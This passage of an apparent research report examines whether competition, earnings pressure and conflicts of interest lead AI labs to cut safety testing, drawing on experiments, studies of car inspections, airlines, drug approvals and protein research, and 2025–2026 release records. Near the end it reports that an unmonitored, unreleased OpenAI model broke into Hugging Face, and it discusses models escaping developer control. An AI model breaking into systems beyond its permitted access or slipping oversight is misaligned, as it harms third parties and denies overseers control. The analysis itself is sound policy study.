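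The main regressions for predicting an unsafe move use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. The table gives results from the fullest of six specifications. The third column converts each coefficient into its effect on a player who would otherwise have had an even chance of playing unsafe.

| What had happened in the race | Coefficient | A 50% chance of an unsafe move becomes | p-value |
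|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was unsafe (own last move safe, race level) | 0.607 | 65% | 0.002 |
| The player was one step behind, after both chose safe | 0.296 | 57% | 0.048 |
| The player's own first move was unsafe | 0.217 | 55% | between 0.05 and 0.10 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. It can be taken at face value only if researchers decided in advance to look for that pattern. Researchers who search through many patterns will find a few with p-values around 0.048 by luck, and far fewer around 0.002.

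The reaction to the rival is the most robust of the three results, since it is positive and significant in every specification of the main regressions that includes it. The effect of falling behind is much less robust. Its p-value rises to 0.113 when the regression leaves out the player's first move, and among players who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Players who like the unsafe move get ahead by making it, which could hide a real fear of falling behind. Still, the evidence does not fully support the paper's title.

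Even the reaction to the rival shrinks in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, to a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057). That version may understate the effect, because two strangers who both play unsafe a lot probably do so partly because they copy each other, and the baseline absorbs some of that copying. It seems fairly safe to conclude that players reacted to their rivals, but the strength of the reaction is too uncertain to quote a figure.

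The bigger limitation is that no version of the experiment had people develop the technology alone, so nobody can tell how many of the unsafe moves came from competition and how many from the extra points. The accidents also hurt only the player who caused them, and the loser of the race was completely safe. In the race models where a disaster hits everyone, coming second does not protect a lab.

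### Gambling more and working harder

Earlier experiments on contests support the idea that people take more risks when they are behind. In a tournament run by Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012), trailing players took significantly more risk than front runners, and they took more risk as they fell further behind.

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, had two players choose between a safe and a risky strategy. They varied the size of the leader's advantage and how correlated the two risky outcomes were. Both factors mattered, mostly as theory predicted. A gamble helps a trailing player if it can succeed while the leader plays safe or fails. If both gambles succeed or fail together, the leader can protect the lead by copying the trailing player. Frontier labs use similar methods, so a lab in front has a reason to match a shortcut that a lab behind takes. This makes the strong reaction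 to the rival's last move in the 2026 experiment more believable.

Experiments on effort had different results. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a theory of patent races, in which firms spend money to reach an invention first. He found only limited support for the theory, since leaders did not outspend followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a later experiment with a similar design, found that players tried hardest when they were level, a little less when they led and least when they followed. The results differ on whether leaders generally try harder than followers, but neither experiment found that falling behind makes people work harder.

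Fernández Domingos and Han's unsafe move is both faster and riskier, so it combines the two responses. A real lab can choose them separately, by buying more chips or by skipping tests. If labs behave like the players in these contests, those that have recently fallen behind should test the least, and those that are level with their rivals should spend the most.

People don't always find the risky strategy that is best in theory, though. In the two-person contest in *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (2010), both players would have done best by choosing the more random option, since neither needs to work hard when luck decides the result, but they never learned to choose it. A race model that assumes people calculate perfectly can therefore overstate risk-taking as well as understate it.

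### How a role bends an honest estimate

Players in the 2026 racing experiment could always see their odds on the screen. A release team has to estimate the danger from incomplete tests, and its interests can influence that estimate as well as the release decision.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which people negotiated a settlement as plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Everyone read the same case file, but some learned which side they were on before reading it and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side first settled less often. The natural explanation is that they noticed and remembered the evidence that helped them.

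*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a follow-up using the same case, shows the size of the bias. The study asked 98 MBA students to guess what a real judge had awarded and rewarded them for accuracy. Among pairs who negotiated in the ordinary way, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. That gap was about 70% of the judge's actual award of $30,560, although both sides had read the same pages. Over a third of these pairs failed to settle in time and ran up the maximum legal fees.

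The effect may be smaller than that. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and found a substantially smaller difference in the same direction. Its Bayesian analysis, which compared a real effect with no effect, shifted most of the credibility to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, which seems generous.

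Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested auditors, whose profession requires them to be impartial. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five borderline cases. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037). Neither age nor years of experience made a difference.

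The eight-point difference appeared even though the pressure was weak, since nobody met a client or stood to lose one. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned auditor bias and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. However, when the same auditors put their own values on the disputed items, the bias towards the client was not statistically significant.

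Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments on private belief, each with 112 people recruited from campuses and through newspaper advertisements. Participants acted as the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or as an adviser to one of them. After advising in public, each adviser gave the experimenters a confidential valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to that of a panel of professors, which was $14 million. In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers presumably believed their valuations, since being wrong lost them money.

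The advisers also underestimated how far off their valuations were. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the other experiment, 57% of advisers bet they were within $1.5 million of the panel's valuation, but only 25% were.

The way advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private valuations. Those on a fixed fee also leaned towards their side. This suggests that a lab couldn't cure biased testing just by taking away its testers' shares, because working for one side may be enough to bias them. But the comparison of pay schemes had only about nine advisers for each combination of side and scheme, and the performance pay was worth 50 cents per $1 million of sale price. We can infer very little from it about employees with an average of more than $40 million in company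 stock.

### Convincing yourself first

Lab leaders assess their models, but they also have to persuade investors, recruits and governments, and doing that persuading may shift their own beliefs before anyone asks them a question.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people an intelligence test, then told half of them they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, under rules that rewarded an honest answer. The average estimate was 62.0% among people who expected to persuade interviewers and 57.8% among the others. The true average is 50%, so both groups were overconfident, but the prospect of persuading someone added 4.2 points.

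That result is fragile. Its p-value is 0.049, and it loses significance if one unusually modest participant is excluded. A second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, of 6.4 points, with a p-value of 0.006. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same effect, and also that people who expected to persuade others looked for information that would flatter them.

The self-deception also earned participants higher ratings from interviewers. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants partly random hints about their scores, so some became more confident by luck alone. Each extra point of private confidence raised the interviewers' ratings by about a third of a point, and some of that effect remained after accounting for what participants claimed. The benefit did not appear when interviewers first took a short tutorial in spotting lies.

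Companies choose leaders partly for their ability to persuade. If conviction makes people more persuasive, lab leaders may be unusually convinced of their own case, even if nobody in the company lies.

These results weaken the most obvious test of whether competition distorts releases, finding out how dangerous a lab privately thought its model was. The two labs in the worked game prefer to wait only if they put the chance of danger above one in six. Suppose the real chance is 20%, but the release team honestly estimates it at 15%. The team would release early even without a rival, and would see no reason to sign an agreement to wait.

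A five-point shift is about what Schwardmann and van der Weele measured, but nobody knows whether estimates of danger shift as easily as people's opinions of themselves. The team in the example believes its own reassurance and is still biased, so proof of its sincerity would rule out lying but not distortion. The same process can lead a company that profits from sounding dangerous, or a critic whose career depends on AI being dangerous, to sincerely overestimate the danger.

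### Would a company do better than its employees?

A lab that releases a harmful model can lose billions, far more than the $3 a student loses by guessing badly. Executives therefore have a strong reason to check their judgement, and they have testers, lawyers and sometimes a board committee to check it for them. *A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing* (Nelson, 2010) treats auditors as people who weigh incentives, which implies that a large enough lawsuit or loss of reputation should outweigh the wish to please a client.

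Moore and colleagues replied that penalties can only correct a bias that people know they have. Penalties are also distant and uncertain, whereas the auditor knows the client well and would face their displeasure immediately. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The auditors in the experiment leaned towards their imaginary client even though auditors have legal duties and, unlike safety testers at AI labs, licences to lose.

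Professionals also seem to show the bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports it among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating real contracts in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, note that earlier research had found it in practising lawyers too.

The best evidence that organisations can overcome the bias comes from *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, which tested a claim that auditors find objectivity "psychologically impossible". Players in the role of auditor showed a self-serving bias, but it disappeared when they belonged to groups that put social pressure on members to follow the group's goals. A safety team that takes pride in its own standards might protect its members in the same way. But the effect depends on what the group's goals are,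 and a company that believes its lead is good for the world can put the same kind of pressure on a tester who wants another month before release.

Experience should help only where people find out that they were wrong. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that, to learn from experience, a litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly, do worse than expected each time, and blame their own judgement instead of the judges. Labs get quick feedback on ordinary failures, since users report a jailbreak or broken code within days. They get almost none on catastrophes, which are rare or have never happened. A lab's estimates of everyday failures therefore deserve more trust than its estimates of disaster, even when the same careful people make both.

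Whether a review board helps probably depends on what it asks for. In earlier work with the lawsuit case, Babcock and Loewenstein had told people about the bias, but this made no difference. People expected their opponent to show it and thought themselves immune. In the 1997 experiment, half the pairs instead had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The experiment had just 49 pairs, and some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But listing weaknesses takes little effort, and there is some evidence for a board that makes the release team write down the best reasons to hold the model back. A training session on conflicts of interest lacks that support.

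Large stakes at a lab could make judgement better or worse, because money gives people both a reason to be accurate and a reason to want a particular answer. The experiments can't show which motive is stronger when billions of dollars depend on a single decision. They do give a reason to ask who employs the tester, since the two groups of auditors read the same five cases and differed only in whom they imagined working for. An outside firm that a lab chooses and pays to test its model is in the position of the group that approved more accounts, even if everyone there is honest and works for a fixed fee. A government institute is closer to the other group, although it has its own superiors to please.

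## What measured effects in other industries show

In New York State and Chile, drivers choose and pay the private station that tests their car's emissions. New York's stations, about 11,000 of them, ran 28 million tests in four years. With records like these, a researcher can compare firms under heavy commercial pressure with similar firms under less, and measure the difference in safety. An AI lab that hires an outside firm to test its model has a similar arrangement, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and nobody knows how many of their models should have failed.

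Studies of this kind cover three pressures. Rivalry is the fear that a competitor will get the customer, or the credit, first. Earnings pressure is a manager's need to reach a profit figure that investors expect, and even a monopolist can feel it. Financial constraint is a shortage of cash for maintenance, training or tests that managers want but can't afford. These pressures need different remedies. If every lab agreed to wait a month before its next release, that would relieve rivalry, but a lab short of cash would use up more of it while waiting.

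### When a rival opens nearby

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) compared New York car inspection stations with different numbers of nearby competitors. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations compete by being lenient instead of by charging less. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. For each additional rival within 0.2 miles, the share of cars that passed was just under 0.1 percentage points higher, against an average of 93%. About 700 of every 10,000 cars fail, and with one more rival nearby, roughly nine of those would pass.

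The effect is small, but it looks like cheating. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, can't lose customers, and they did not become more lenient when more stations operated nearby. Leniency also rose only for cars from before the 2001 model year, whose tests are easier to rig. Newly opened stations, which need customers most, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

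The effects were much larger in Chile, where the government decides by public tender how many firms may test cars in each town. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied 13 markets where the government let in more competitors, following the same old cars at the same stations over time. After a competitor arrived, the pass rate for emissions at existing stations rose by about 5 points from 90%, so they rejected about half as many polluting cars. The rise began about six months before the new station opened, perhaps because existing stations wanted a reputation for easy passes. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20%, although that estimate comes from only seven markets with a new competitor, and the effect fades after two years.

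Most of the increase in pass rates came with the first rival, and later ones added little. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where many stations already had plenty of competition. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, a city with many competing firms. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because there are only 13 markets, and the estimates shrink if the analysis leaves out each station's own trend over time.

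The same problem could mislead anyone who studies AI labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete closely, so comparing months when a rival is about to launch with quieter months might show almost no difference, even if competition had long ago changed how all three release models.

The Chilean stations cheated even though they, too, had good reason to stay honest. Two stations in a town share a fixed number of drivers, and cheating puts their licences at risk, so both would do better if neither cheated. Barahona and colleagues propose letting firms bid to be a town's only tester, or assigning each driver to a station and charging drivers who switch. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a regulator that assigns an outside tester to each lab, so that testers have no reason to please the company they test.

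Large manufacturers behave similarly. A study of carmakers linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*.

### Racing to publish a protein

Because AI labs compete largely over release dates, structural biology is a better comparison than inspection stations, which compete through leniency. Structural biology teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. A public archive records how long each team took between collecting its data and depositing its result, and provides objective scores for the result's quality.

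In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025; Carolyn Stein, not the author of the short-termism model) used facts known before a project began to predict how many citations each protein would attract, then compared proteins near the top and bottom of that ranking. Those near the top were over 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams. Scientists finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

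Adjusting for proteins' size and complexity, which could make promising ones harder to work out, reduced the quality gap by only a tenth. The gap also appeared among projects led by the same scientist. The most useful comparison is with publicly funded groups whose job is to map as many proteins as possible and who publish only about a fifth of their results in journals. The quality of their work also fell on promising proteins, but by much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. In their survey experiment, scientists expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks if told that a project was very competitive.

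Proteins that actually ended up in a race were no worse than the others, which fits this account less well. Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists respond to the races they fear, which may never happen. This is plausible and matches the rumour-driven race in the economic models, but it means the evidence rests on which proteins ought to attract rivals.

The public groups were also more than a year faster on average, mostly because they didn't wait to write a paper. That saved time without affecting quality, and an AI lab can do the same by automating its tests.

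Later teams made up most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. AI labs also repair models after release, which may be reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. Repairs don't help if someone has already used the model to build a weapon, or if the lab has published the weights, because it can't take back the copies.

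### Just reaching the profit target

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined what managers do when profits are close to stock analysts' forecasts. They matched injury records from individual American shops and factories to their owners' earnings, for 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. According to their summary, injury and illness rates were 5–15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast than in periods when it missed the forecast or beat it comfortably.

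A busy year is an unlikely explanation for that pattern, because it would also raise injuries at companies that beat their forecasts easily. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in optional spending. This is close to what Stein's model of short-termism predicts. But companies don't land just above a forecast at random, and those that land there may differ from other companies in ways the study could not measure.

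Airlines show a similar pattern. According to BYU News, Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past (*BYU study finds unexplored link*). Each 10% gap between an airline's profit and its target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Postponing maintenance gains an airline nothing if it is certain to miss its target, and is unnecessary if it is certain to reach it.

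Investors therefore have more reason to worry about a lab that narrowly hits its revenue plan than about one that misses it badly. On this evidence, earnings pressure on OpenAI was fairly weak in the autumn, when its revenue was well below plan.

All the companies in Caskey and Ozel's study had analysts forecasting their profits, so the study can't show whether going public makes a company less careful. That would require comparing listed companies with private ones, or the same companies before and after they listed. Anthropic's share sale is therefore a weaker reason for suspicion than the injury figures might suggest, although outsiders will now publish a profit forecast for the company to meet every quarter.

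Caskey and Ozel think managers may not realise that their push for output causes injuries. They suggest that disclosing safety data promptly would help investors recognise companies that focus too much on earnings. A lab could similarly publish how many days its testers had with each model.

### Too little money for safety

Airline accidents are so rare that one company's record provides almost no evidence of whether financial trouble makes it less safe. Large American carriers had about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s. At that rate, an airline making 200,000 flights a year would expect 0.6 accidents a year. If a shortage of cash raised its risk by a fifth, it would expect 0.72. A statistician would need nearly 370 years of records from both this airline and an identical one with healthy finances to tell them apart.

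Earlier studies with fewer airlines had found little connection between profits and accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, pooled 35 airlines over 30 years and found that those with lower profits had more accidents the following year, particularly if they were small or medium-sized. Because Rose used the previous year's profits, the cost of the accidents can't explain the result, though weak management could still cause both low profits and accidents.

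Rose also counted incidents, hazardous events that stop short of serious harm. They are about thirty times as common as accidents, but careful airlines may report more of them and so look less safe. A count of the risks that AI labs disclose in their system cards would have the same flaw.

Rose's results imply that an airline becomes more dangerous when its profits collapse, while Madsen's imply that it becomes safer. Rose studied an earlier period and mostly large carriers, and measured how profitable an airline was, whereas Madsen measured how far its profitability had moved from its own past level. Neither result seems strong enough to overturn the other. They have opposite implications for OpenAI, which is missing its plan and spending more cash than it brings in.

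The effects of financial constraint on safety have a fairly simple remedy. Rose suggested that the findings could guide where the government sends safety inspectors, which would mean more visits to airlines in financial trouble. Similarly, a government institute could spend more of its testing time on AI labs that will soon need to raise money.

### Rushing without a profit motive

Drug regulators also rush, even though they own no shares in the medicines they approve. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that nearly 19% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of harmful side effects than comparable drugs approved at other times.

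Companies don't seem to have caused this by timing their applications for risky drugs. In the American data, drugs due for a decision in December, based on their application dates, were no more harmful than others. Approvals also surged in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in Europe, and the drugs approved in that surge had more side effects. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials want to finish their pending work.

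Side-effect reports are an imperfect measure of safety because a popular drug gets more of them however safe it is. Cohen and colleagues could adjust for popularity only in the United States. There, the main December estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance when they compare drugs for the same disease in the same year. If regulators are normally too cautious, some of the rushed approvals may have done more good than harm.

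Official deadlines may have a similar effect. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that American regulators approved many drugs just before their deadlines, and that these drugs were more often withdrawn or given severe safety warnings. Other researchers have challenged earlier findings of this kind.

People at an AI lab can therefore cut testing short to make a launch date even if no rival is close and no investor is watching. Money may have set the date, but shortened testing before a launch doesn't prove it. Cohen and colleagues suggest holding back drugs approved in a busy period for one more review. A lab could add a similar review, without any agreement with its competitors, by having a second team reread the test results a week after the release team signs off.

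### Who pays when something goes wrong

Chile's stations also became more lenient about brakes, lights and steering. Pass rates for safety checks rose by about 5 percentage points, as they did for emissions, but Barahona and colleagues found no rise in accidents. They suggest that drivers notice bad brakes even when the station passes the car, and then fix them or drive more carefully. Drivers have a strong reason to fix their brakes but very little reason to fix their exhaust, which mostly harms other people. The study could have missed a small effect, because accidents have many other causes.

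Liability seems to help too. *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations*, an account of the injury study in the trade magazine ISHN, notes that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. It was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, which come with safety standards. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could put testing requirements in their contracts without passing a new law.

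Reputation is harder to rely on. Rose pointed out that passengers, staff and insurers have reasons to punish an unsafe airline, but can do so only if they know it is unsafe. Savage, in a chapter on airline economics, observed that safety is arguably an airline's most important quality, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. AI may be an exception, since Anthropic does advertise its caution, but its customers still can't see most of the safety work they pay extra for.

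None of this is evidence that competition itself made a product safer. Safety held up better where the people who could demand it, such as drivers, employers and government buyers, also suffered the consequences when it was lacking.

### How far the findings apply to AI labs

AI labs resemble companies in these industries in three ways. They work to launch dates, outsiders can't see how thorough their tests were, and a rival may release something better within weeks. Rivalry probably matters most, because it applies to every lab and has the strongest evidence. The studies of cars and proteins both had comparison groups that faced less competition. The evidence for earnings pressure is decent, but it comes from companies with quarterly forecasts. Until recently, Google and Meta were the only such companies among the largest American labs. Financial constraint has the weakest evidence and applies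 mainly to OpenAI.

Some of the differences suggest labs would behave worse. Inspection stations cheated despite supervision. New York revoked the licences of 66 stations in 2010, and Chilean officials make unannounced visits every week. AI labs, by contrast, need no licence to release a model. Labs also lack accident statistics, so insurers can't price their risks.

Other differences favour the labs. A garage that passes a dirty car gives its customer what they want, but few businesses want an unsafe model, even if many want one sooner or with fewer restrictions. A lab also has far more to lose from a scandal than a garage does. Where founders have voting control, as at Meta, the chief executive is less likely to lose his job over a missed forecast.

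Applying any single number to AI labs would be a mistake, but most of the effects are moderate, such as up to 15% more injuries or about 20% more side effects. The exception is Chile, where stations rejected half as many polluting cars and the pollution reached people who weren't their customers. If labs behave like these firms, they will rarely release a model they know is dangerous. They are more likely to drop a follow-up test, starting with tests for harms to people who aren't their customers.

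## Release records and written safety rules of the labs

Four labs launched new models within three days in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of the coverage, Altman told CNBC that everybody was iterating faster and that the cluster of releases came partly from people getting back from their summer holidays.

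Launch dates are the easiest evidence on release speed to collect because they are public. How long a lab tests a model and why it rewrites a safety rule matter more, but they are much harder to observe.

### The release calendar

The table gives the main releases of five labs and leaves out most of the smaller, cheaper models. Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* links several of the dates to the labs' own documents. The GPT-5.6 date is the day OpenAI opened the model to everyone, and the Gemini 4 Argon date is the day Google announced it.

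| Lab | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), GPT-4.1 (Apr 14), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23), GPT-5.6 (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) |
| Anthropic | Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (Jul 24), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Opus 5.5 (Sep 22), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) |
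| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19), Gemini 3.8 Flash (Sep 2), Gemini 4 Argon (Sep 30), Gemini 4 Neon (Nov 18) |
| Meta | Llama 4 (Apr 5) | Muse Spark 1.3 (Sep 2) |
| xAI | Grok 4 (Jul 9) | Grok 4.7 (about Sep 21) |

Counts that pool all the labs suggest a steep acceleration. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases at seven labs and found that the average gap between them fell from 29 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. The same labs released 23 flagships in the first half of 2026, about one every eight days. The average lab went from one release every three and a half months in 2025 to one every eight weeks.

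Within a single line of models, though, releases did not clearly speed up in 2026. Anthropic's Opus models came 70, 42, 57 and 60 days apart. OpenAI's main models, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra, came 28, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days apart. Tunguz also found a flat release rate across the major labs in data starting in November 2025.

The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) got a different result in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), where the average gap between Anthropic's flagships falls from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days between July and late September. Both results can be right because Anthropic now has a second line of large models, Fable, and launches them between Opus models. Much of the acceleration within 2026 therefore seems to come from labs selling more products. That still means more work for the testers, but it is different from a lab shortening the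 schedule for its best model.

Google had the most striking run of releases, with four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the first on September 30 as "rolling out soon", and Google opened it to everyone on October 13. Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon followed. The fourth launch was mostly a price cut, since Neon scored only one point above Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability and cost about 17% less per task (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google announced Argon a day after OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. Announcing a model before it is ready lets a lab respond to a rival without cutting testing time.

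Labs seem to time their launches around each other. By 新智元's count, OpenAI released six flagships and Anthropic eight between January and September 22. Three of OpenAI's six launch dates (for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol, released with the smaller Luna) fell within two days of one of Anthropic's. Random dates would produce fewer than one such match on average, and three or more only about 4% of the time. The real odds are a little higher, because labs prefer to launch midweek and because choosing a two-day window after seeing the dates makes matches easier to find.

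Even so, a lab can match a rival's release date without rushing. 钛媒体's *模型发布当天就过时* described three launches in two days that September, with one model overtaken within five hours. Nobody trains and tests a frontier model in five hours, so the lab that overtook it must have had a model almost ready and chosen when to release it. It may even have been holding back a model that had already passed its tests.

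Release dates also allow a rough check of Stein's idea that companies show off before they sell shares. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. This is weak evidence, because a lab that launches a flagship every 26 days has roughly a one in three chance of launching in any given ten days. A proper test would require data on dozens of launches and funding rounds.

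The biggest limitation of release records is that the time between launches does not show how long a lab tested each model. A lab could release a model every month and still test each one for six months if it tested six at a time. Each model would then get less attention, unless the lab hired more testers or automated their work.

AI now helps to build AI, which can also speed up releases without commercial pressure. 新智元 cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development in February and 26% in August. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, suggested in June that labs with such help would be expected to release models faster and faster, and that this was already visible at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) plotted release dates and found that two labs were accelerating and three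 were not.

If fear of rivals were the main cause, all five labs should have sped up, so this result favours Mollick's explanation. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also the two labs preparing to sell shares to the public. Their need for money and their help from AI grew in the same months, and release dates alone can't separate the two effects.

### Days of testing and missing documents

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who described tests with less time and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that the time for testing was six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models.

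GPT-4 is a demanding benchmark for judging how later models are tested, because it was a large jump over anything OpenAI had sold before and the company had to invent many of the tests. A later model that improves slightly on its predecessor needs less new testing work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said automation had let the company strike "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

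Automation is a reasonable defence, but only part of the testing is automated. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published version 2 of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explained that the company needed automated tests "that work well for a faster cadence of model deployment". Every covered model goes through these tests, which measure proxies for dangerous abilities. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and attempts by human experts to misuse the model, happens in what OpenAI calls "deep dives". An internal committee decides when a model needs one.

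OpenAI says the pace of its releases helped shape how it tests. Automated tests are useful because they can run thousands of questions overnight without skipping any, but they find only the dangers their designers thought of. A tester would find the others in the optional part of the testing, which is probably what a busy lab would cut if it wanted to save time without drawing attention.

Several minor updates can add up to a major one even if none of them seems to warrant a full test. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 addressed this by requiring a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of accumulated improvements. The interval had previously been three months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. That is a fair point, but the change also meant fewer tests.

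Several labs published model documentation late or not at all in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25 and published its model card 22 days later. xAI took 42 days to publish one for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and never published one, saying it was not a frontier model. The day after that release, OpenAI promised in its new framework to publish test results for major deployments, but the promise depends a good deal on what OpenAI considers major.

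Practice has improved since then, at least in what the labs publish. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the company's assessment of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability two days before the launch. Legal requirements have helped. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and in May OpenAI (2026) released a separate document explaining how its practices fit the rules in California and the European Union.

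California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation. At the illustrative cost of $100 million per week of delay, a two-hour delay would cost a lab more than the maximum fine. The law probably works mainly through embarrassment, which is a decent incentive to publish a document on time but a poor incentive to do careful work nobody can see. Stein's argument also implies that a lab that cuts corners elsewhere would publish its system cards on time.

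Labs don't routinely publish how many days they spend testing models, so outsiders don't know whether testing time has recovered. One sign that labs are putting more resources into work customers never see is that in August 2026 OpenAI made monitoring compulsory during the later training of its most capable models. This takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That is a substantial amount, but OpenAI introduced the requirement only after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

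### What the rules allow when a rival is careless

Safety frameworks are supposed to settle in advance what a lab will do when caution puts it at a disadvantage. Much of that disadvantage comes from careless rivals, and all the major labs have had to decide how much to relax their rules in response.

Under a clause introduced in its April 2025 framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the risk to everyone and leaves less for OpenAI's own safeguards to prevent. Fortune (2025) reported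 criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks.

OpenAI's reasoning holds for some dangers. If a terrorist can already get help with a pathogen from a rival's unguarded model, a refusal from ChatGPT protects few people. The reasoning fails for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a second such model adds its own risk. The condition about overall risk should rule out those cases, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

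OpenAI could also weaken its safeguards substantially and still keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival. For example, if safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and the rival released its model at 2, OpenAI could go from 8 to 3. In effect, the least careful lab would set the minimum for every lab with a similar clause.

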